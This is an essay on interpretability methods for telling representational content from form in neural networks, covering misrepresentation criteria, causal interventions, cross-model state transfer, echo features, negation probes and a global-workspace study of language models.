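We can modify our original network by doubling the length of the direction for M₁ and having the output layer halve the reading to compensate. A more detailed model could have a variable for the length, which is 1 in the original network and 2 in the modified one. But the difference between 1 and 2 wouldn't represent anything, because both lengths occur for the same letters and lead to the same answers, and nothing in the input corresponds to the difference. In the language model that judged entailment, by contrast, the finer description picked out two words that were in the text.

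So a finer description sometimes reveals more content and sometimes reveals only form. The distinction between form and content holds relative to a level of description, provided that content requires something besides a difference in role. Without that requirement, premise 2 would eliminate the distinction. It is better to state the level one is using than to search for the correct one, and the same is true of how one divides a network into parts.

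### Being able to be wrong

One proposal about what else content requires comes from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, where the pattern consists of one activation vector for each input in a task:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
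2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property of a given input.

A probe gives evidence about the first criterion, and an intervention can give evidence about the second. Harding includes the third because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. We can test it by altering the state so that it indicates a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then classify the sentence as grammatical.

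The third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible, helps to separate content from form. Suppose two networks compare pairs of characters. In the first, the match state comes on only when the characters are the same. In the second, it also comes on when the letter O is paired with the digit 0. If a state represents whatever turns it on, we face the disjunction problem again, because the second state then represents being the same or looking alike, a different content from sameness. But if misrepresentation is possible, both states may represent sameness, and the second network's state is wrong about O and 0. The two states then have the same content but different causal roles. The cause might even be a difference in form elsewhere, for example if the second network uses nearly the same vector for O as for 0.

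If an account of representation leaves no room for error, every difference in what triggers two states becomes a difference in content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that equating representing with the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of carrying information leaves no such room, because in his sense a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Weaker notions of information allow for error. In the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the participants complain that most interpretability research doesn't deal with misrepresentation.

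The causal model alone doesn't decide whether the second network's state is an error or a correct report that two characters look alike. A model that compares characters for sameness fits the network nearly perfectly, and adding an exception for O and 0 makes the fit perfect. If the best-fitting model determined the state's content, the network would never be wrong. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate causal model. They suggest that this preference might be justified if a larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it, or if the simpler model predicts more.

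The task provides one such justification. Given O0AB, the network answers "no" because it treats the first pair as a match and the second as a mismatch, but the right answer is "yes". Harding's criteria include a measure of how good each output is, so they can count this as a failure. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a similar proposal by Mollo and Millière that training selects internal states for their effects, which gives those states functions they can fail to perform. On either view, two networks with identical connections could differ in content if their tasks or histories differed, so an interchange intervention could not detect the difference.

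Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions for representation. They require that a state carry information about something, that the system be able to exploit this information, that doing so enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal part in the mechanism. He objects that a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost if they always hold it the wrong way round, and a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. He is right that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. But the second map is still wrong about those streets, even though the driver never finds out. To separate content from form, we need states that can be right or wrong, whether or not their errors always lead to failure.

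Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto helps with journeys between any two points in the city. The objection seems right, and it gives investigators a reason to test a component on several tasks before deciding what it represents.

### When an intervention misleads

Because networks can compensate for a missing part, a component may have contributed to the output even if intervening on it doesn't change the output. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a kitchen fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. If two directions both carry M₁ and either can produce the answer, changing one may not affect the answer.

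An intervention can also change more than the property under study. Harding points out that one vehicle may carry several contents, so damage to the model's performance may come from losing a different property. She proposes a *control condition*, in which the investigator alters the information about one property and checks that probes for another still make about the same predictions. If they don't, the two contents may share a vehicle and be hard to separate. Williams and colleagues report her argument that iterative null space projection, a popular method for erasing information, fails to distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from competing ones.

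One component of the model Claude 3 Sonnet became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz call this *sensitivity*, and point out that a component for bridges or famous landmarks would show it too. The component was also *specific*, since it was most active only when the bridge was present. When researchers fixed its activity at ten times the normal maximum, the model's output identified the model as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the component. The intervention does show that the component can control the output, but ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. Replacing the component's activity with values recorded on other texts would give better evidence of what it ordinarily does.

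### Different vehicles for one content

If content depends on role at some level of description, it should be possible for quite different vehicles to carry the same content. Lists of letters provide an example. Geiger and colleagues mention experiments by Csordás and colleagues in which small recurrent networks learned to repeat lists without giving each position its own vector, as a tensor product would. Each letter had a direction, and its position determined the size of the step along that direction. If the sizes were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the list A, B, A would be

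$$1 \cdot a + 0.1 \cdot b + 0.01 \cdot a = 1.01\,a + 0.1\,b.$$

Both copies of A lie along one line, so a network has to use their relative sizes to separate them. The state represents the same list as a tensor product would, and a network could repeat the list from either one. But a linear probe that worked on one scheme would fail on the other, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that only one of the networks represented the order of the letters.

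A more ambitious test is to take a state from one language model and see whether it works in another. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, using four small and medium-sized models: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. A separate network, called the projection, learned to turn a middle-layer state of one model into the state that another model has for the same question.

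The first test used 20 new questions. The projection succeeded on a question if its output was closer to the second model's real state for that question than to that model's states for the other 19, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. It succeeded 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs drawn from Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture. So in the first three pairs, states that differed in form shared enough information about a question for a learned translation to match them fairly often.

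In the second test, an intervention, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the second model the prompt "Answer:", replaced its state at the end of the prompt with a translated one, and let it write up to 25 tokens. He then computed a state from this new text and checked whether the nearest of the 20 questions was the one whose state he had inserted. As a control, he inserted the translated state of a different question. He ran 30 trials for each pair of models, using ten questions three times each.

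| Transfer | Correct question | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 passed the test fixed in advance, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for the three comparisons. It succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, and with 6 successes the corrected p-value would have been about 0.09. The statistical test also treats the 30 trials as independent, although each question appears three times. The transfers with Mistral failed even though projections into Mistral had done as well as any in the first test, so matching states is evidently not enough to make a translated state work in another model.

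The successful cases were also rather odd. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and after receiving one about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle transferred and the meaning did not. This conclusion is cautious, but it describes the experiment strangely, because the projection makes a new vector for the second model, so the vehicle certainly changed. If the translation preserved anything, it was some coarse part of the content, such as the fact that the question concerned geometry or counting, and a few examples chosen after the fact can't establish even that.

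There are other reasons for caution. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and two of the four models ran at reduced numerical precision. AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistics, drafted the paper and checked its citations, and an AI panel, rather than outside reviewers, reviewed it before submission. However, the author directed the work and has published the data and code.

The same study includes a simpler test of whether one content has one vehicle within a model. It compared how similar the states were for 12 pairs of near-synonyms and for other pairs of words. Mistral was the only model in which the near-synonyms were reliably more alike than the other pairs at every layer tested. At one layer of Phi-3, their average similarity was 0.689, below the 0.805 expected from the other pairs. These results are what we would expect if words with nearly the same meaning could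 have quite different vehicles. However, 12 pairs provide only weak evidence, and near-synonyms may differ slightly in content.

A more decisive experiment would combine transfer with a known causal model. One could train two networks to compare pairs of letters, translate the state for M₁ from the first network to the second, swap it in, and predict the second network's answer. If the predictions held for letters that weren't used to fit the translation, two different vehicles would have the same role at that level of description.

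## Finding components that change what a symbol does

If a symbol has different effects in two contexts, the context may have replaced it with another symbol, or may have left it unchanged and added a contextual modifier. To tell these cases apart, an investigator can put many symbols through the same change of context and check whether the same component appears each time.

### Isolating the shared change

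Suppose a language model treats all sorts of everyday problems as the umbrella network treats rain, so that it gives advice about a problem only if the text states it and not if the text merely supposes it. The investigator wants to know whether the model has a component that marks suppositions in general. The search has four steps:

1. Hold the symbol fixed and vary the context. For each problem, record the activation at the full stop of a statement ("It is raining.") and of a supposition ("Suppose it is raining.").
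2. Isolate the shared change by subtracting within each pair and averaging the differences.
3. Add this average to the state for a problem that wasn't used in step 2.
4. Subtract it from the state for a supposition, and see whether the original effects return.

With activations of only two numbers, the second step might look like this:

| Problem | Stated | Supposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.1, 3.9) | (0.1, 2.9) |
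| Fire | (5.0, 0.0) | (4.8, 3.2) | (−0.2, 3.2) |
| Late trains | (3.0, 2.0) | (3.1, 4.9) | (0.1, 2.9) |

The average change is (0, 3). If this is a modifier for suppositions, adding it to the state for "There is a strike" should stop the advice to leave home early but keep the list of consequences. Subtracting it from the state for "Suppose there is a flood" should bring back the advice to move upstairs. That would be evidence that the symbol for a flood was there all along and that the component was suppressing some of its usual effects. Adding or subtracting a random vector of the same length should have neither effect.

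The previous example of 50 symbols in 6 contexts left open whether a component modifies a symbol or merely sits beside it. As *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out, later computation can make the effects of two components reinforce, suppress or depend on one another, even if the activation is a simple sum. Its method is to keep or remove different subsets of components, leave the rest of the activation fixed, and measure the response each time. With one symbol and one possible modifier there are four cases, and one can calculate

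$$\text{interaction} = E(\text{both}) - E(\text{symbol}) - E(\text{modifier}) + E(\text{neither}),$$

where E is the size of some effect. If E is 1 when the model recommends an umbrella and 0 otherwise, the interaction between rain and supposition is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. If the two components had independent effects, it would be zero. A contextual modifier should therefore produce an interaction, although a change in surroundings can produce one too.

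Another useful test is a text with two problems, such as "Suppose it is raining. There is also a fire." If the component modifies only the symbol for rain, the model should still advise calling the fire brigade. If the model doesn't, the component works more like a general instruction to give no advice.

### Two features for "cat"

For this search, the investigator must already know which contexts to compare. A *sparse autoencoder* can suggest components without this knowledge. One layer of this separate network calculates how strongly each feature on a long list is present, and most of these strengths are zero. Another layer multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents, often by looking at the texts that activate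 it most.

Suppose an autoencoder finds one feature that is active when the current word is "cat" and another that is active when the previous word was "cat". These could be two symbols, or one symbol with a modifier. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain how a single symbol could produce both features. A plain sum loses the order of its items, as it did with the fractions 3/7 and 7/3, but a network could keep the order by transforming one item before adding it:

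$$r = x + Ay.$$

Here x and y are the vectors for the two items, and A is a fixed matrix. If A is a random rotation in a high-dimensional space, it turns the vector for "cat" nearly perpendicular to its original direction. An autoencoder trained on such sums would probably learn two features for each concept, one for when it appears as x and one for when it appears as y. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo" features.

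For example, let *cat* be (1, 0, 0, 0) and *dog* be (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and let A exchange the first two numbers with the last two. The echo of *cat* is then (0, 0, 1, 0), and the echo of *dog* is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The two *cat* vectors are perpendicular, so comparing them directly would not show that they are related. But *cat* and *dog* have a similarity of 0.6, and so do their echoes. Matching similarities across many concepts would be evidence that one rule produces all the echoes.

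A rule like this is not quite a contextual modifier as defined earlier, because the state needn't contain a separate component for A. Similarly, mirror writing applies the same rule to every word, but the page contains no sign for "mirrored" that one could remove. One can still undo the change by applying the rule in reverse. A filler-role binding is closer to our definition because the role has its own vector.

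The two features might also come from the autoencoder rather than the model. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several specific ones in a larger autoencoder, and *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its own cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature and activating both would increase the training loss. So an investigator who finds two features for "cat" should check whether they also appear in other autoencoders, and whether changing each one affects the model.

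A list of features can also hide a lot of structure. Zhang and McCoy constructed an autoencoder from filler-role bindings. Its features, such as *actor* as subject, look like separate items, but shared vectors for words and positions generate all of them. This autoencoder accounted for 98.5% of the variance in GPT-OSS-20b's activations, compared with 99.0% for one trained in the usual way. However, a list of unrelated features could account for just as much of the variance.

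Echo features could also cause practical problems. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token to each token, and some of the text is toxic. A probe trained on harmless function words may learn the echo direction, because the toxic word came just before. The probe would predict toxic text well, but removing the echo might barely change the model's output if the next word depends more on the original direction. The best direction for predicting behaviour would then differ from the best one for controlling it.

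### One trait in two slots

Wattenberg and Viégas said it was an open question whether real networks work like this. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated something similar in the language model Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They recorded a middle layer's activation at every full stop and trained a probe to identify the traits of all the characters described so far.

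The probe contained four linear classifiers and a routing mechanism that chose between them. Without being assigned roles, one classifier came to specialise in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. A full stop in Bob's description therefore carries Bob's trait in what Bogdan and Lindsey call the "current-entity slot" and Alice's trait in the "prior-entity slot".

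The weights of these two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model seems to have at least two directions for each trait. If one rotation turned every current-entity direction into the matching prior-entity direction, the similarities between traits would be the same in both slots. Across the 105 pairs among 15 traits, the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.34, well short of 1. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that no uniform rotation relates the classifiers.

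This counts against the neatest version of the echo hypothesis, but other matrices remain possible. If the 15 directions in the first slot are independent, then for any other 15 directions, some matrix will turn the first set into the second. To test the hypothesis, one would have to restrict the allowed matrices, find one using some of the traits, and check it on the rest. Probe weights are also an imperfect guide to the vehicles, because they depend on what the classifier has to tell apart.

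The model uses the two slots differently. It relies on the current-entity slot to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though the prior-entity slot contains the same information, but it uses both slots to say who came after Alice. The limitation shows up when a model is asked what Bob prepares in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer is drinks. The model has to encode one fact about Alice and another about Bob in the word "food". Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, did poorly on this task, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it.

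This looks like a difference in form. The directions seem to mean "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave", so one can be true while the other is false at the same point in the text. But the state in Alice's description and the later state in Bob's are both correct if Alice is brave. Similarly, "It is raining today", said on Monday, and "It rained yesterday", said on Tuesday, are about the same rain. If a state's content is what would make it correct, the two states have the same content, although the model can use one in ways that it can't use the other. This classification is only moderately secure, because the states also occur at different points in the text, so their surroundings differ, and someone who includes conceptual role in content could still call this a difference in content.

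### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence changes what would make it correct. "Paris is in Spain" is correct only if Paris is in Spain, but with "not" added, the sentence is correct only if Paris isn't there. If a model represents both sentences properly, its overall states for the two differ in content, even though the symbols for Paris and Spain needn't change. This makes "not" an obvious place to look for a contextual modifier.

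Most of the relevant evidence concerns directions for truth. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes sometimes scored below chance on negated statements. A probe whose output was unrelated to truth would be right about half the time, so a score below chance means the probe tended to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

A simple formula gives this result. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is

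$$h = \tau g + \tau p\, q,$$

where g and q are two directions. Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that several open language models fit this pattern. For example, if g is (1, 0) and q is (0, 2):

| Statement | τ | p | State | Reading along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
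| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A probe trained on the affirmative statements would naturally use the direction (1, 2), which misclassifies both negated statements. The direction (1, 0) classifies all four statements correctly. If g and q are perpendicular, the reversal happens whenever q is longer than g.

The direction q can be described as a truth direction that reverses with polarity, which suggests that negation modifies a symbol for truth. But τp is also the truth value of the sentence without "not". For "Paris is not in Spain", τp is −1, and "Paris is in Spain" is false. So the state can also be described as containing two symbols, one for the truth of the whole sentence and one for the truth of the sentence inside it, in which case q doesn't reverse. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, but the second seems simpler because each symbol keeps one meaning.

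The four-step search would miss this kind of negation. Negating "Paris is in France" changes the state from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), which adds (−2, 0). Negating "Paris is in Spain" adds (2, 0). With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average change is zero. An investigator would have to look for a matrix that reverses the sign of the first number, like A in the echo hypothesis, rather than a vector to add. Double negation would be a good test, because reversing a sign twice restores the original value, whereas adding the same vector twice doesn't.

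We can be fairly confident that negation changes the content of the whole sentence, at least in a model that answers questions about negated sentences correctly. This conclusion rests on the meaning of "not" and the model's answers rather than on the probes. It is much less clear whether any component of the model modifies a symbol. One could test this by reversing the first coordinate for statements that weren't used to find it. If the coordinate does modify a symbol, the model should change its answer about whether the whole sentence is true but keep its answer about where Paris is.

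### Inside and outside the workspace

The same content may also have different effects depending on where it occurs in a model's activations. Anthropic found this in its study of the J-space, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In neuroscience, a *global workspace* is a shared store whose contents many otherwise separate brain processes can use.

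To find the J-space, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation affects the model's final activations at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of the effect. Combining this matrix with the model's output layer gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a state along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "Spanish" now or later. The J-space is the set of states that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

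In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and then did one of four kinds of task. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the "Spanish" and "French" directions at the question and left everything else unchanged. When the model had to name the language, its answer changed from Spanish to French. When it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. The results were similar for all eight passages. The swap affected the tasks differently even though "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all of them.

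In this experiment, the researchers made the swap only at the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by using the passage itself. Another experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. The model received eleven passages with lines of a certain length and had to continue the text, give the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. The same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65 when the model had to give the length, and from F to S when it had to give the first letter.

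The researchers also split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Each time, they swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. For two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", they split the vector for the unstated step, here *spider*.

| What they exchanged | Naming an item the model chose | Two-step question |
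|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, success meant that the new item was among the model's top five outputs, and in the two-step task it meant that the new answer came first. The part inside the J-space contained only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step task, yet it produced most of the effect. Some of this is true by construction, because the researchers chose the directions for their effects on words. The two-step results are more informative because the model never has to produce the word "spider".

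The state for "Spanish" inside the J-space is the same vehicle in all four tasks. It affects some answers and not others because the tasks differ, so this is a difference in surroundings. The difference between states inside and outside the J-space is harder to classify. In the line-length experiment, it looks like a difference in form. Two different vehicles carry information about the length of the line, and only one of them is available for answering questions. The study describes the J-space as re-encoding content in a verbal format, which would make the state inside it a copy in another form rather than an unchanged symbol with a modifier attached.

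However, the two vehicles may not have the same content. The state that guides the line break could represent how much room is left on the line rather than how many characters it has. Shared content is even less certain for the split vectors. The part outside the J-space is what remained after a subtraction, and the original vectors came from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, so the remainder could represent related facts or a suitable way to begin an answer. Its weak effects might then reflect a difference in content.

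Words such as "imagine" in the J-space are better candidates for attitudes than access to the workspace is. Access resembles belief in that a thinker can use a belief in reasoning, but the belief box puts the same kind of sentence to different uses, whereas here the vectors themselves differ. When the model had to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, both "orange" and words such as "imagine" and "thinking" appeared in the J-space. The study suggests that words such as "fake" or "imagined" might affect how the model interprets other representations. If so, they would be contextual modifiers, and perhaps written tags for attitudes. One could test this by removing "imagine" and checking whether the model starts to treat the orange as part of the text.

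The different causal roles are therefore fairly secure for these tasks and models, but classifying the difference as one of form is tentative. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide an outside commentary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the researchers revised the study partly in response to their questions. But Anthropic did most of the experiments itself, on its own models.

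### Changing the output language

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder and grouped those that seemed to do the same job. The model appeared to combine an operation (finding the opposite), a word (*small*) and an output language. The researchers then changed each of these separately:

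| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace the features for opposites with those for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | Replace the features for *small* with those for *hot* | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Replace the features for one language with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

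The features for synonyms and for *hot* came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential for all three. To get a synonym, the researchers also had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal, although the change began to work at about four times the normal level in every language.

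Other work supports the idea of a shared symbol. In the J-space study, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was answering a Chinese question about the opposite of "small". Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* reports that researchers could predictably change a model's outputs even though the outputs were in other languages.

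Exchanging the "Spanish" direction in the J-space for "French" didn't stop the model from continuing in Spanish, which suggests that this direction doesn't set the output language. In Haiku, however, changing the language features did change the language of the answer. The component that lets a model name a language may therefore be different from the one that makes it use the language. This conclusion is tentative because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

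### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines these tests with the four-way classification of content, form, attitude and surroundings.

1. *Identification.* Pick out the symbol and the contexts without using the effect that needs explaining.
2. *Transfer.* Find the change that a context makes to some symbols, and apply it to others. If it works only for the original symbols, treat the combinations as separate symbols for now. If it works for new ones, there is a shared component or rule.
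3. *Removal.* Take the change out again, at its normal strength. If the original effects return, the symbol was probably there throughout. If they don't, the context may have replaced it.
4. *Correctness.* Ask what would make the whole state correct with and without the change. If the answers differ, the whole states differ in content, even if the symbol inside them is the same.
5. *Use.* If the answers are the same, look at what the change does. If it alters how the model uses any content, such as whether the content guides action, it is a difference in attitude. If it brings in separate information that combines with the symbol by a fixed rule, it is a difference in surroundings. If it only exchanges one vehicle for another with the same content, it is a difference in form.

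In the language case, the symbol is the group of features for *large*, and the contexts are the three languages. The identification of the symbol is only partly satisfactory, because the researchers chose some features for their influence on the answer as well as for the texts that activate them.

Transfer works well, though on a small scale. When *hot* replaces *small*, the model still answers in the language of the prompt, so the language component isn't specific to one word. The component works for both synonyms and opposites. A stricter test would take the language features from one set of words and use them to change the output language for a hundred others.

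To test removal, the researchers replaced one language with another instead of only taking the first away. The operation and the word stayed the same, which is good evidence that the same symbol was there before and after. Removing the language without replacing it might also be informative. The features for *large* affect the English word more directly than its counterparts in other languages, so English seems to be something like a default. Without any language features, the model might answer "large" whatever the language of the prompt.

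"Large", "grand" and 大 all name an opposite of "small", so changing the language doesn't affect whether the answer is right about size. Answering a French question in English may still be the wrong choice of language. The language component plausibly has its own content about this, for example that the text is in French.

As for use, the model gives each word as its answer, so the cases don't differ in attitude. The language component supplies separate information, which later layers use to choose a word. The internal symbol for *large* therefore has the same content and form in each case, but its effects differ because its surroundings differ. The output words differ in form. This classification is reasonably secure for the shared symbol in these prompts, but less secure for the whole mechanism, because only 10 of the 27 features were highly influential in all three languages, and the method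 couldn't capture an important step in which the features for opposites seem to change where the model directs its attention.

The procedure doesn't always give an answer. Some words have no exact translation, so changing the language may slightly alter the content. MIT notes that this may be true of culturally specific knowledge. Removal can fail because another part of the network compensates, and then the result doesn't show whether the context replaced the symbol. One component can also have two effects, such as recording that the author is supposing something and making the model suppose it too, which would be a difference in both surroundings and attitude. The correctness test also requires an account of what the states are about. In the line-length case, we would first have to find out whether the state that guides the line break is wrong when the model has miscounted the characters,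 or only when it has misjudged the remaining space.
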